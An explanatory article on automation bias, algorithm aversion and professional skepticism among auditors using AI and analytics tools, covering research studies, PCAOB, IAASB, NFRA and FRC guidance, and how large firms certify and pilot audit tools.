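# Professional skepticism and automation bias among auditors who rely on AI tools

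## Audit judgment and the two ways to misuse a tool's advice

In an external audit, accountants who are independent of a company examine the financial statements its management has prepared. They gather evidence and publish an opinion on whether the statements present the company's finances fairly. Investors and lenders use that opinion because they cannot inspect the books themselves. Audit firms now do part of this work with software that analyses a client's records, scores transactions for risk, estimates uncertain amounts or drafts text. An auditor can trust such a tool too much and accept a wrong output that other evidence contradicts, or trust it too little and set aside an output that was right. Psychologists had described both failures, mostly in cockpits and forecasting tasks, before audit teams began using the current tools.

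### What an audit is for

In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the standards for auditing listed companies. Its *AS 1000* (2024), on the auditor's general responsibilities, requires auditors to obtain reasonable assurance that the financial statements are free of material misstatement, whether from error or fraud. Reasonable assurance is a high level of assurance but not certainty, so there is always some chance that auditors will give a clean opinion on statements that are materially wrong. Auditors call this chance audit risk and plan their work to reduce it to an appropriately low level.

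A misstatement is a gap between what the company reported and what the accounting rules require, such as revenue booked a month early or a loan loss left out. The PCAOB's *AS 2105* takes its test of materiality from the US Supreme Court. A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would have seen it as significantly altering the "total mix" of information available. Materiality therefore depends on more than size. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2810*, auditors must judge uncorrected misstatements both individually and together, so ten small ones can be material together even if none is material alone.

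A large company records far more transactions than any team could read, so auditors test samples. Suppose a client has revenue of $50 million across 20,000 invoices, and the team checks 60 of them against delivery records. If errors make those 60 invoices 1 percent too high in total, the simplest projection is that total revenue is overstated by about $500,000, with a margin of error that depends on the sample. In an analytical procedure, the auditor predicts a balance, such as rental income from the number of flats and the average rent, and investigates if the recorded figure differs too much from the prediction. For an estimate such as a loan-loss allowance, no invoice can confirm the amount, so the auditor has to test management's method and assumptions or develop a separate figure. The PCAOB has separate standards for sampling, analytical procedures and estimates.

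Junior staff do much of the testing and record the work, the evidence and their conclusions in workpapers. More senior colleagues review these, up to the engagement partner, who is responsible for the audit. The PCAOB treats this documentation as the basis for reviewing quality because it gives reviewers a written record of the evidence. But a reviewer who reads only the workpaper sees a tool's output as the junior accepted it, so a wrong output with a tidy explanation can pass every level of review unless someone checks it against the contract or the bank record.

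### The tools

Rule-based analytics apply a predefined test, such as matching every invoice to an order and a delivery note, or listing every journal entry posted at a weekend. The software can run the rule on all 20,000 invoices, which is called full-population testing, and flag any that fail as exceptions. An exception may be a misstatement or a false positive, such as one caused by a mistyped number on a delivery note. Full-population testing removes the risk that a sample doesn't represent the whole, but it doesn't correct a badly chosen rule. A fictitious sale with a full set of forged documents still passes the matching test.

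In 2024, the PCAOB amended its standards on technology-assisted analysis, its term for analysing electronic information with technology-based tools. According to a notice in the Federal Register (2024), the purpose was to make auditors who use such analysis less likely to issue a report without enough evidence.

A machine-learning score comes from patterns in data instead of a written rule. The model ranks journal entries or customers by how unusual or risky they look, and the auditor tests from the top of the list. Often nobody can point to a single reason for a high score. Auditors can also easily mistake a low score for proof that an entry is fine. Estimate models produce a figure, such as the share of a loan book that borrowers will fail to repay.

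Generative AI assistants, which run on language models, summarise documents, answer questions and draft workpapers. The results of some of these tasks are much easier to check than others. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (Huang, Xiao and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a loan covenant. An accountant can check the extracted terms against the agreement, but needs judgment to decide whether an uncertain refinancing plan changes the conclusion about the borrower's survival. The paper also warns that a fluent rationale may contain unsupported claims.

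Agentic AI carries out several steps toward a goal with some autonomy. It might fetch bank statements, match them to the ledger, investigate the differences and write up the result, so an early error can affect later steps before anyone reviews the work. The difficulty of a task is a poor guide to where generative and agentic tools will make errors. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., February 2026) called performance "jagged": leading systems answered expert-level questions but struggled with some seemingly simpler tasks, including recovering from basic errors in longer workflows. An auditor who has seen an assistant handle a hard lease question therefore has little evidence that it copied the dates correctly.

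### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking. Some of the earliest evidence comes from a 1992 aviation study, in which Mosier and colleagues put pilots through a simulated engine fire. An automated checklist wrongly advised the pilots to shut down the engine that was not burning. Three quarters of them complied, although other cockpit indicators contradicted the advice. With a traditional checklist, a quarter made the same mistake. In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) start from this experiment to work out what the term should cover.

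The pilots who shut down the good engine made a commission error because they acted on a tool's wrong output. An omission error is missing a problem because the tool did not flag it, as when a pilot overlooks a drift in altitude because the autopilot gives no alert. An auditor who adopts a model's mistaken loan-loss figure makes a commission error, and the figure stays on file. Omission errors leave less evidence. If a risk model gives a December sale a low risk score and nobody opens the contract, which sets delivery for January, the workpapers may hold no trace of a decision.

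Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) reviews the experiments and proposes one model for both automation bias and complacency. Complacency sets in when manual tasks compete with an automated one for a person's attention. According to Jovchevski and colleagues' summary of the paper, both come from overtrust. Bias grows when an aid recommends a specific action instead of supporting the user's analysis, and when it gives users no indication of confidence for each case. An audit tool that proposes an allowance to the nearest dollar, with no range, seems to have both features.

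Some researchers dispute that overtrust is the main cause. They argue that people follow the machine's cue to save the effort of looking further, whatever they think of the machine. Skitka and colleagues (2000) found only a weak link between commission errors and a belief that computers make better decisions. In their earlier work, where contrary data were easy to reach, such beliefs had strongly predicted compliance. In an audit, contrary evidence is often in another system or in the client's contract files, so effort may matter at least as much as belief, though this is an inference from other settings.

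On either account, following a wrong output is automation bias only if evidence against it was accessible. An auditor who used a wrong figure that nothing accessible contradicted made an error, but it would be unfair to call it bias. Jovchevski and colleagues also distinguish weak automation bias, in which the person never consults the contradicting evidence, from strong automation bias, in which the person knows of it and follows the machine anyway. The first looks like negligence and the second is deference. They would also leave out errors caused by an unreasonable workload. When a crowded reporting season leads to such errors, the fault moves to whoever set the workload.

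### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Algorithm aversion is giving advice less weight because it comes from an algorithm than the same advice would get from a person. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, ran five studies of how it arises. In the first, 361 people played a business-school admissions officer and forecast how well real past applicants had done. Some first saw 15 forecasts by a statistical model, along with the true results. Others got the same feedback on their own forecasts, on both, or on neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine a cash bonus. People who had seen the model's performance, including its errors, chose it less often. This cost them money, since the model's forecasts were worth $1.78 on average and the participants' own $1.38.

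The effect held even when the gap in accuracy was much wider. In two studies on airline passenger numbers by US state, the human forecasters' error was 90 to 97 percent larger than the model's, yet watching the model perform still made people less willing to use it. Across the five studies, 83 percent of those who saw both forecasters perform saw the model do better. Even these people were less likely to choose the model than people who had never seen it perform, although the difference was not statistically significant in the smaller airline study. Seeing the model's mistakes lowered confidence in the model every time, while seeing the human's larger mistakes lowered confidence in the human in only one of the four studies that tested this.

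Many later writers overgeneralized when they cited this as proof that people distrust algorithms in general. In *Algorithm appreciation* (2019), Logg, Minson and Moore asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph, gave them all the same advice, 163 pounds (he weighed 164), and let them guess again. Some read that the figure came from an algorithm, others that it was the average guess of earlier participants. People moved 45 percent of the way toward the advice when they thought an algorithm had produced it and 30 percent when they thought people had. Giving the same advice more weight because it supposedly came from an algorithm is called algorithm appreciation. The effect recurred for song rankings and for guesses about romantic attraction, a result for which 119 researchers, on average, predicted the opposite.

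The two sets of findings are fairly consistent. Participants in the studies by Logg and colleagues had no record of the algorithm's errors, and the participants of Dietvorst and colleagues who also lacked such a record preferred the model or were indifferent. Some apparent aversion to algorithms is attachment to one's own view. When Logg and colleagues reused the airline task, 88 percent of participants preferred the algorithm's estimate to another participant's, but only 66 percent preferred it to their own.

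Logg and colleagues compared 70 US national security professionals with 301 members of the public on a weight guess and three forecasts. The professionals gave little weight to advice from either people or algorithms, so this was not strictly algorithm aversion. With algorithmic advice, their forecasts were less accurate than the public's. The result is relevant to auditors, who may also be attached to their own professional views.

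None of these studies recruited auditors, and their tools were simple. The pilots had an automated checklist, Dietvorst's participants had a statistical model built on past data, and Logg's participants had an unexplained "algorithm" that in most of the experiments averaged other people's guesses. It is unclear how far the results apply to a language model that supports its advice with paragraphs of explanation.

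### Four cases

A tool's output is right or wrong, and the auditor follows it or overrides it.

| | Auditor follows | Auditor overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Tool right | Sound reliance | A correct output goes to waste; algorithm aversion, if the same advice from a person would have counted for more |
| Tool wrong | Commission or omission error; automation bias, if contrary evidence was within reach | The auditor catches the tool's error |

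Calibrated reliance means accepting a tool's answer when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. How often an auditor follows the tool does not show whether this is happening. Suppose a tool classifies 100 transactions as correct or misstated and gets 95 of them right. One auditor overrides exactly the five wrong answers and ends with 100 correct conclusions. A second auditor also overrides five answers, but all five were right, and ends with 90. Both followed the tool 95 percent of the time. A third auditor who accepts every answer without reading it ends with 95, more than the second. If the tool were right on only 60 of the 100, an auditor who followed it 95 percent of the time would accept at least 35 wrong answers.

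Telling these people apart takes two rates: the share of right outputs that an auditor follows and the share of wrong outputs that the auditor overrides. Measuring either rate requires knowing which outputs were wrong. Experimenters can know this by planting the errors, but on a live engagement an error may surface only years later in a restatement, or never. Huang and colleagues likewise write that reliance in accounting work "is not a quality measure in itself", and they add that a checkpoint meant to curb deference could also lead people to reject sound advice. Their proposed system of checks has not yet been shown to improve judgment.

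### Weight of advice

Where the output is a number, an auditor can follow it part of the way. Researchers measure how far with the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

In an invented example, an auditor first estimates a client's loan-loss allowance at $11 million, the tool estimates $14 million, and the auditor settles on $12 million. The weight is (12 − 11) / (14 − 11), or one third. It is 0 if the auditor ignores the tool and 1 if the auditor adopts its figure. It is negative if the auditor moves away from the tool's figure and above 1 if the auditor overshoots it; Logg and colleagues reset such values to 0 and 1 respectively. If the tool's figure equals the auditor's first estimate, the denominator is zero and the weight is undefined, so the measure cannot capture the reassurance an auditor gets from a tool that agrees.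 The measure also requires the auditor to make an estimate before seeing the tool's figure.

The right weight for advice depends on how accurate it is compared with the person's own estimate. In another experiment with 671 people, Logg and colleagues told some that their advice came from one randomly chosen participant and others that it came from an algorithm that drew on the estimates of 314. To be as accurate as possible, people should have given the single participant's estimate a weight of about 0.5 and the algorithm's a weight of 1. They gave the algorithm more weight than the single participant, 0.34 compared with 0.24, but fell further short of the right weight for the algorithm.

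In the invented case, a weight of one third is too little if the tool has a good record on similar loans and the auditor's $11 million was a rough first pass, but too much if the tool's data left out collateral that the borrowers have since pledged. The choice of weight can change the outcome of the audit. Suppose management's books show an allowance of $10.5 million and the auditor treats a difference of $2 million as material. If the auditor settles on $12 million, the difference is $1.5 million and, on size alone, the auditor can accept management's figure. At $14 million, the difference is $3.5 million and the auditor has to ask for a correction. The difference reaches $2 million at an estimate of $12.5 million, which corresponds to a weight of one half.

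## What regulators mean by skepticism when a machine does the work

Professional skepticism means keeping a questioning mind and critically assessing audit evidence, including evidence that a tool produces. Auditing standards required it long before software could choose what to test. The client in the earlier example has revenue of $50 million across 20,000 invoices. The audit firm has approved a tool that scores every invoice for risk and picks the 60 with the highest scores. A junior auditor checks those 60 against contracts and delivery records, finds no errors and tests no others. The workpaper lists the invoices, the checks and the results, with one sentence noting that the tool made the selection.

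The junior may have studied the 60 invoices carefully, but nobody has questioned the ranking that left out the other 19,940. Whether this team was skeptical depends on how skepticism is defined. Standard setters and regulators have treated it, often in the same text, as an attitude, a set of actions and a duty that an inspector can check in the audit file.

### Skepticism as an attitude

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes the International Standards on Auditing (ISAs), which many countries adopt. Its general standard, ISA 200, defines skepticism as an attitude that combines a questioning mind, alertness to conditions that may indicate misstatement through error or fraud, and a critical assessment of audit evidence (quoted in the IAASB staff publication *Professional Skepticism in the Fraud and Going Concern Standards*, 2025). A passage that South Africa's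 audit regulator reprinted in IRBA's *Professional Skepticism in the 2014 IAASB Handbook* explains that auditors must keep this attitude in all aspects of planning and performing an audit, even though the other standards do not repeat the requirement. The duty therefore applies to choosing invoices as well as checking them.

The PCAOB's AS 1000 also defines skepticism as an attitude and makes it part of due professional care. The definition includes critically assessing both audit evidence and "other information" that auditors obtain to comply with PCAOB standards. When the PCAOB (2024) adopted AS 1000, it replaced older wording that, according to its *Professional Skepticism Briefing Paper*, covered only audit evidence. The change matters for the 60 invoices because a team might argue that a risk ranking is not audit evidence, since it doesn't prove that any invoice is right. The team would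 find it much harder to argue that the ranking is not information it obtained for the audit.

Under either definition, the junior may well have exercised skepticism on the 60 delivery records, but nobody can tell whether anyone exercised it on the ranking. A junior who thought hard about the other 19,940 invoices and decided the tool had chosen well would leave the same workpaper as one who never thought about them. The file would have to include the reasons for accepting the selection to show the difference. The IAASB staff accept that there is no single way to demonstrate skepticism.

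The IAASB's revised fraud standard, *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)*, goes somewhat further. It takes effect for periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026, so it will first apply to calendar-year companies in their 2027 audits. Under the old text, auditors had to stay skeptical whatever their past experience of management's honesty. According to IAASB staff, the board kept that duty but deleted the reference to past experience because even mentioning it might weaken the "fresh pair of eyes" that the board wants on each audit. The board also deleted a sentence that let auditors accept documents as genuine unless they had reason to think otherwise, although ISA 200 keeps that general principle.

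ISA 240 (Revised) newly requires auditors responding to a fraud risk to design and perform their procedures without favouring evidence that supports management or avoiding evidence that may contradict it. This covers the choice of the 60 invoices, which is part of designing the test. If the tool learned mostly from clerical errors, it may give low scores to fictitious sales with tidy paperwork. A team that has identified a risk of fictitious sales should check whether it does. The file would then need to show how the 60 invoices address that risk. An explanatory paragraph adds that automated tools may enhance skepticism, for example by revealing unusual trends in large data sets, but do not replace it.

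### Neutrality or presumptive doubt

None of these definitions specifies what an auditor should assume at the start. Under the PCAOB's earlier standard, auditors were to presume neither honesty nor dishonesty in the company they audit, according to the summary in Global Relay's *PCAOB AS 1015*. Researchers call this the neutral stance. Hurtt (2010) is close to this stance. Her questionnaire measures skepticism as a personal trait that includes suspending judgment until there is enough evidence. Nelson (2009), in a review of the research, preferred presumptive doubt. In his account, auditors show skepticism by rating the risk that an assertion is wrong higher than other auditors would, given the same information.

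A neutral auditor would not assume that the tool's ranking is good or bad, and would look for evidence of how well the tool works on clients like this one. An auditor with presumptive doubt would start by assuming the ranking has missed something and test invoices outside the 60 until the results were reassuring. Presumptive doubt should catch more of the tool's errors, but more skepticism does not always improve calibration, because it may also lead auditors to override more correct outputs and spend hours on sound invoices.

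The deletion in ISA 240 (Revised) raises the question of whether auditors should set aside a tool's past performance as well as their past experience of management's honesty. They probably should not, because a measured error rate is much better evidence than an impression of someone's character. But a good record on retailers is weak evidence of how the tool will perform on a shipbuilder whose contracts run for years, and a team that accepts the tool because "it has always worked" has the same weakness that the IAASB was trying to remove.

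### Skepticism as a set of actions

In ISA 220 (Revised), its 2020 standard on managing the quality of an individual audit, the IAASB described skepticism more in terms of observable behaviour. The Philippine standard setter, the AASC, adopted the standard and reproduced its full text in *Philippine Standard on Auditing 220 (Revised)* (2021). Under the standard, a team may demonstrate skepticism through its "actions and communications", including steps to counter bias or a shortage of resources.

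Automation bias entered the international auditing standards through the explanatory material to ISA 220 (Revised). The material lists overreliance on automated tools among the impediments to skepticism, along with tight budgets and deadlines. It also includes automation bias among six unconscious biases, defining it as favouring automated output "even when human reasoning or contradictory information raises questions" about its reliability or fitness for purpose. The material describes what a team may do about these problems, but automation bias does not appear in the standard's binding requirements.

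Like Jovchevski and colleagues' account, this definition requires some reason for doubt, so testing only the 60 invoices is not bias in itself. It would be bias if the team knew that December deliveries had run late and saw that the tool had picked no December invoices.

The engagement partner must take responsibility for using the tool appropriately, but under the explanatory material the partner can ordinarily depend on the firm's own programmes for developing and maintaining approved technology, and need not review every workpaper. A partner could therefore satisfy much of this standard without looking at the list of 60. Ordinary actions would show skepticism: the team discusses why the tool chose these invoices, the junior asks a more experienced colleague about a gap, or the partner extends the test. The file should record whichever of these took place.

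The IAASB's *Technology Frequently Asked Questions* (2021) describes such actions more concretely. It is non-authoritative support material, so auditors need not follow it. It defines overreliance as depending excessively on an automated tool or on a client's system, for instance by using a tool without understanding it. In one example, an auditor extracts the actual cost of lumber from a client's system. The figure is much higher than last year's, although the auditor remembers that lumber prices have been falling. The auditor accepts it anyway because the client built the system for this purpose, which is strong automation bias in Jovchevski and colleagues' sense.

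A second example, about a garden centre, is much closer to the case of the 60 invoices. The auditor's tool searches the journal entries with 50 preset routines, and the bias would be to run all 50 without thinking about the client. After consulting a more experienced colleague, the auditor drops the search for weekend entries, because the centre trades at weekends, but keeps the search for entries ending in 999 or 000, which would be unusual there. The centre also closes in December and January, so any revenue posted in those months is suspicious, and the auditor writes a new routine to find it. Skepticism here means comparing the tool's criteria with what the auditor knows about the client. The team with the 60 invoices could do the same by listing what would make a sale suspicious at this company and checking whether the risk score reflects it.

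The IAASB also advises people who design audit tools. A program that proposes a materiality threshold may ask for an explanation only when the auditor changes the preset figure. The IAASB suggests also asking why the preset is appropriate. Otherwise, accepting the figure without thinking about it is easier than questioning it. Another suggestion, that a risk tool should ask auditors whether they agree with its output, seems weaker, because a busy auditor can answer yes without looking. The material cites no experiment showing that such prompts improve judgments. The IAASB also argues that technology can reduce confirmation bias and groupthink because software isn't subject to social pressure, though its programming can be biased.

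The ethics rules also address bias. Trinidad and Tobago Newsday's *How auditors can exercise scepticism and avoid bias* quotes the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) on how conscious or unconscious bias affects accountants' professional judgment when they deal with threats to their ethical principles. The IESBA's Code gives automation bias as an example, and its 2023 technology revisions require accountants to determine whether using a technology's output is appropriate for the intended purpose. The Greek audit oversight board, HAASOB (2022), encouraged firms to recognise the biases described in both the auditing and ethics standards. Under the Code, the junior would have to consider whether a list of high-risk invoices is an appropriate basis for a conclusion about all revenue.

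The IAASB has since worried about warning auditors too much. Its *Catalog of Issues and Possible Actions* (2025) reports stakeholders' objections that dwelling on the challenges of technology might unintentionally stifle innovation. The board's task force, which was revising the evidence standard, ISA 500, therefore moved the passage on automation bias to follow the description of technology's benefits.

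### Skepticism that an inspector can check

*General Principles for Technology Adoption in Audit* (2026) describes the necessary records in more detail. It was written by the staff of India's National Financial Reporting Authority (NFRA), which oversees the auditors of public interest entities. Business Standard reported its release in July. The paper covers tools from ordinary data analytics to agentic AI, whether a firm builds or licenses them. The staff wrote it to raise awareness, and they state in a disclaimer that it is neither a standard nor a recommendation of the authority. They present its ten principles as existing duties applied to technology.

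The principles neither require nor forbid any particular tool. Auditors keep full responsibility for the opinion and cannot blame technology for a wrong conclusion. A tool's output becomes audit evidence, or an input to it, only after the auditor has evaluated its relevance and reliability, as with any other source. The person who relies on the output must exercise the skepticism, however convincing the output looks. Firms must validate a tool before using it on a live audit, revalidate it after material changes and monitor it while it is in use. They must also protect client data and, when technology is material to the audit approach, be able to explain its use to those who oversee the company.

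The two remaining principles concern proportion. The effort a firm puts into validating a tool should reflect the risk the tool poses to audit quality. NFRA contrasts a translation aid with an agentic tool that selects and tests samples. How much an auditor needs to understand and document about an output depends instead on how material that output is to the opinion. A translation aid is a low-risk tool, but if its translation of one delivery clause decides which year a $5 million sale belongs to, the auditor needs to examine that translation closely.

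The staff's definition of automation bias is broader than the one in ISA 220 (Revised). They describe it as accepting plausible results "with less challenge than a human-prepared equivalent would receive". If a colleague had handed the junior a list of 60 invoices, the junior would probably have asked how the colleague chose them. Under this definition, failing to ask the same about the tool's list is automation bias, even if nothing contradicted the list. Researchers can easily make this comparison in an experiment like those of Logg and colleagues, but it is much harder on a real audit, because an inspector has to guess how the junior would have treated a colleague's list. NFRA adds that excessive reliance may also breach the ethical principles of competence and due care.

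The paper's practical advice makes the weakness of the 60-invoice file fairly plain. Auditors should evaluate the logic behind a risk score as well as the result, and should not accept a "low risk" label without periodically testing it. The team should therefore have:

- checked that the invoice data were complete and accurate before the tool used them;
- recorded why it chose this tool, and in which version and configuration;
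- examined how the tool scored the invoices and tested the "low risk" classification of the other 19,940;
- kept a trail from which an experienced outside auditor could understand what the tool did, along with the extent of human review.

The workpaper contains one sentence about the tool and shows none of this. Under NFRA's principles, both the junior who relied on the list and the reviewers should have questioned it.

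The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA) issued a practice aid in October 2026. Bacudo (2026) reported in *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors* that one part covers companies that use AI in their financial reporting and the other covers audit firms that use it themselves. Engagement partners must understand the tools on their audits, confirm that the firm has approved them and make sure staff use them correctly. The partner on the 60-invoice audit would therefore need to know how the ranking works, which ISA 220 (Revised) does not clearly require for an approved tool. To show that they met these requirements, the partner could document the firm's approval, the planned use of the tool and their review of how the junior used it. The AICPA plans to add more questions and answers on auditors' use of AI.

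In May 2026 the PCAOB listed a research project on what it may need to do as auditors and companies use more "technology-based tools", according to Nexairi (2026), an accounting technology site. Nexairi's own guess is that the PCAOB will propose a standard in the second half of 2027. The project adds no duty for the junior or the partner, so AS 1000 still governs their skepticism when they audit a listed US company.

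The IAASB recorded in its catalog that regulators repeatedly found auditors did not consistently consider whether the data going into a tool were relevant and reliable, whether the procedure worked as designed, or whether the output served its purpose. The catalog also lists basic documentation questions that auditors were asking and that have lacked a settled answer internationally, such as whether to keep the input data and whether to record each change to a tool's settings or only the final ones. The question about settings matters a great deal for the 60 invoices. If the team ran the tool three times with different settings and kept the list that looked easiest to test, a file with only the final settings would not show the earlier runs.

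The revision of ISA 500 might have resolved some of this. New Zealand's External Reporting Board (XRB) recorded that the revision was meant to adapt the standard to automated tools and to emphasise skepticism in judging evidence. The draft contained a requirement aimed at the three deficiencies, but by May 2025 the IAASB had paused the revision and moved the work into a broader project on audit evidence and risk response. The IAASB had yet to decide whether to include the requirement in the new standard.

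### Does accountability settle how much to check?

Regulators often stress that a person remains accountable. Richard Moriarty, chief executive of the UK's Financial Reporting Council (FRC), told City AM that the FRC's role was "not to regulate algorithms" but to regulate the people accountable for deploying, using and controlling them (*AI will not replace auditors' judgment, says regulator chief*). The FRC's March 2026 guidance on generative and agentic AI also leaves firms and partners fully responsible, according to ACCA's *AI-related risks in audit* (2026).

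There is a good case for holding the partner accountable for the use of AI tools rather than setting exact rules for them. Tools change faster than standards, and a rule written for one model may be useless for the next. A partner who will answer for the opinion has a reason to find out what a tool can and can't do. Accountability also prevents a firm from blaming its vendor. Standards have long left much of the review of human work to judgment, so it is not obvious that a tool needs a more exact rule.

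ISA 220 (Revised) gives the partner factors for deciding how closely to supervise and review a junior's work, including the junior's competence, their experience with the client and the assessed risk of misstatement. For an approved tool, it largely leaves that decision to the firm's policies. Before the NFRA paper appeared, the Indian research organisation DAKSH argued in *AI in Audit Oversight* that better detection by regulators could not replace standards on how auditors rely on AI. NFRA's staff have since supplied part of the missing guidance by telling auditors to vary their effort with the risk of the tool and the materiality of its output, but they do not say by how much.

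Suppose two partners accept full responsibility for the audit and decide to test the invoices that the tool scored as low risk. One has the team check 40 at random, and the other has it check 300. If 1 percent of the 19,940 invoices contain errors, the chance of finding none of them is about 67 percent with the first check and about 5 percent with the second. Yet both partners are equally accountable, and both can truthfully write that they tested the classification.

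Accountability can also push auditors to check too much. The UK and Irish accountancy bodies' draft statement on AI ethics, as summarised by ACCA, advises accountants to validate all inputs and outputs. Taken literally, this would require the team to rescore 20,000 invoices by hand, leaving little reason to use the tool. The threat of blame is also a weaker safeguard against too little checking than it seems, because an error among the untested invoices may never be found.

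Human accountability therefore seems to determine who answers for a bad opinion, but not how much the auditor should check. A sensible amount depends on how often the tool misses errors at similar clients and how large an error the team can tolerate, so a single number for every audit would not work well. With both figures, a team could work out a defensible number of extra invoices to check. The IAASB has yet to settle whether auditors must always understand a tool's logic or may sometimes judge it by its outputs alone. If outputs are enough, the size of the extra check matters even more, because it may be the only safeguard against a clean opinion based on a bad ranking.

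## Approving a tool and stating its limits

The partner on the 60-invoice audit didn't build the ranking tool and would struggle to test it alone. Large firms do this centrally through certification, in which specialists test and approve a tool before audit teams use it. The partner can infer from the approval that the software worked as its designers intended on the test data. The team still has to check whether the tool suits this client's contracts and whether the junior loaded all 20,000 invoices.

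In the UK, the quality management standard ISQM (UK) 1 requires firms to set objectives for obtaining, maintaining and using suitable technology. The FRC's *Thematic Review* (2025) covers how the six largest firms (BDO, Deloitte, EY, Forvis Mazars, KPMG and PwC) certify tools that assess risk or gather audit evidence. The regulator sent the firms information requests in April 2024, met each of them that summer, read policies and templates, and observed the certification process for a small sample of tools. It published the review in June 2025, but the firms' replies describe the second quarter of 2024, so their practice may have changed since. The FRC studied processes and controls, so the review can't show how often an approved tool is wrong.

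### From a request to a purchase

Anyone in the audit practice at these six firms can generally propose a tool, but every firm requires a formal business case before it buys or builds one. The business case sets out what the tool should do, and the methodology staff who write the firm's audit procedures usually advise on it. Some firms leave the detailed data requirements until later. An audit team can therefore assume that a tool was chosen or built for an audit purpose, but that purpose may not fit the team's own client.

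The firms preferred to get tools from their global networks. If no suitable tool existed there, most would rather build one than buy it. The FRC expects smaller firms to buy more often. When buying tools, all six firms considered the vendor's controls, data security and confidentiality, sometimes through questionnaires or independent assurance reports. These checks are useful, but strong data protection does not ensure that a tool detects misstatements.

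UK firms did not always re-examine tools that their global network had approved. Two firms required a UK owner and a UK certification, which could rely partly on the global work. At the other extreme, the UK firm did no testing beyond whatever it had contributed to the global approval. The FRC considered UK certification effective because it ensures that someone has assessed matters such as data confidentiality from the UK firm's point of view.

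### Testing and pilots

All six firms tested whether a tool worked as intended and produced reliable outputs from its input data. They might compare the output with the expected result, or review the tool's logic or code. Such testing can be nearly conclusive for a rule that matches invoices to delivery notes. For example, testers can remove ten delivery notes and check whether the tool flags the ten matching invoices.

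A learned risk ranking is harder to test because most invoices have no correct rank. Suppose the testers plant 100 invoices with wrong amounts and the tool places 95 of them near the top. The testers then have good evidence that the tool can flag wrong amounts, but almost none that it can flag fictitious sales with forged paperwork. A team worried about fictitious sales would need to know which errors the testers planted, and it can't learn that from the word "approved".

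Testing also does not check the input data. The firms agreed that audit teams are responsible for checking that the data they load are complete and accurate, although some central templates did not state this explicitly. If a client's export leaves out December, an approved tool can correctly rank the transactions from the other eleven months, but the audit will still miss the December sales.

Most of the UK firms used the same certification process whatever the tool's assessed risk, so their teams can't assume that a tool that selects samples was tested more rigorously than one that adds up a ledger. NFRA's staff, by contrast, want riskier tools to be validated more thoroughly.

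Firms often pilot a tool before full release, and some run the pilot on lower-risk audits of companies that are not public interest entities. This limits the damage if the tool fails, but the tool can then finish its pilot with little testing on the complicated clients where its mistakes would matter most.

Firms have since tried much larger pilots. According to The Irish Times' *AI asked ‘better questions’ than KPMG accountants in pilot audit of effectiveness* (2026), KPMG ran more than 100 AI agents on the accounts of an unnamed FTSE 250 company, in parallel with the normal audit. A partner signed off the experimental audit, but KPMG did not rely on it for the real opinion. Cath Burnet, the firm's UK head of audit, said the agents dug deeper than the regular team in several cases. In one area, a person had to step in because an agent failed to match a set of regulations to the company's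 documents. PwC has also run several parallel audits.

The parallel design is sensible because a mistake harms nobody outside the firm. But KPMG's assessment of its own agents does not establish their error rate. Staff also gave the agents information about the business and earlier audits, checked their work periodically and challenged their conclusions, so the trial tested people and agents together.

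KPMG plans to extend the project to up to 20 larger audits. If each of the 20 contained one material misstatement and the agents had a 10 percent chance of missing each one, they would still catch all 20 about 12 percent of the time. In practice, many of the audits may contain no material misstatement, and if the agents and the accountants overlook the same error, comparing their work won't reveal it. Planting known errors in copies of client data would give the firm a much better estimate of how often the agents miss them.

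### Limits that reach the audit team

Only two of the six firms wrote a tool's limitations or restrictions on its use into the certification template. The others told the FRC that they would communicate these through training and guidance where relevant. But they typically gave formal training only on global tools that many audits would use, so an auditor using a specialised tool might learn of a limit only by reading the guidance closely.

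For the invoice tool, a useful statement of limits might read: "The tool learned from corrected billing errors. It has not been tested on fictitious sales. Teams should not use it for contracts longer than a year." A team that read this would know to design another test for fictitious sales. If the approval lists no limits, the team can't tell whether the tool has no relevant limits or nobody wrote them down.

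An approval could restrict auditors' use of an AI agent's insights to advise their clients, even if the agent never made a mistake. According to The Irish Times, the FRC warned in November 2026 that using AI this way could pose a "distinct threat" to auditors' integrity and independence.

Other tools bypassed central certification. Some firms exempted tools that only a "small number" of teams used. Some older tools predated the formal process. The firms said they had tested these tools at the time, but the evidence may be less formal. Teams also write their own routines for a single client, in a language such as Python or a data-analysis package such as Alteryx. A firm's approval of Alteryx does not cover the routines that auditors build with it. Most firms required the team to assess each routine on a form and keep the form on the audit file, but the wording of some forms suggested that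 completing them was optional.

The gap was wider for AI. Firms were already starting to use machine-learning tools that search all of a client's journals for unusual entries, and they acknowledged that their existing processes might not address the added risks. They planned to add checks, and the FRC urged them to do it as soon as possible. It listed matters to consider, including the data behind the model, possible bias, and whether auditors could interpret the output. A team that relies on an AI tool approved in 2024 should therefore ask whether the firm has reassessed the tool under newer criteria.

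### Releasing a tool without overselling it

Auditors sometimes resist new tools, and a firm may respond by telling them how advanced a tool is. Koreff and Perreault (2023), in *Is Sophistication Always Better?*, tested how this message affects an auditor's judgment of a complex estimate. The experiment involved 84 external auditors recruited through one researcher's professional network, according to Accounting Today's *How good they think their tools are can impact auditor judgment*.

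The task concerned goodwill, the amount by which the price of an acquired business exceeds the value of its identifiable net assets. If the business later loses value, the company may have to write the goodwill down. In the case, management had concluded that the fair value of a business unit was high enough to avoid a write-down. The researchers had planted errors and inconsistencies in the assumptions behind this value, and these implied that it was too high. The auditors had to make a preliminary judgment about whether the value was reasonable.

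The researchers told some participants that the engagement partner thought earlier audits had been too skeptical, and told others that the partner thought those audits had not been skeptical enough. They also told each participant that the analytics tool was either more or less sophisticated than others on the market.

When the partner thought earlier audits had been too skeptical, auditors who were told their tool was more sophisticated gave too much weight to evidence for the gentler conclusion. Auditors who were told the same tool was less sophisticated did not. The researchers call this a halo effect, in which a good impression of one thing influences the judgment of something else. When the partner worried about too little skepticism, the description of the tool made no difference.

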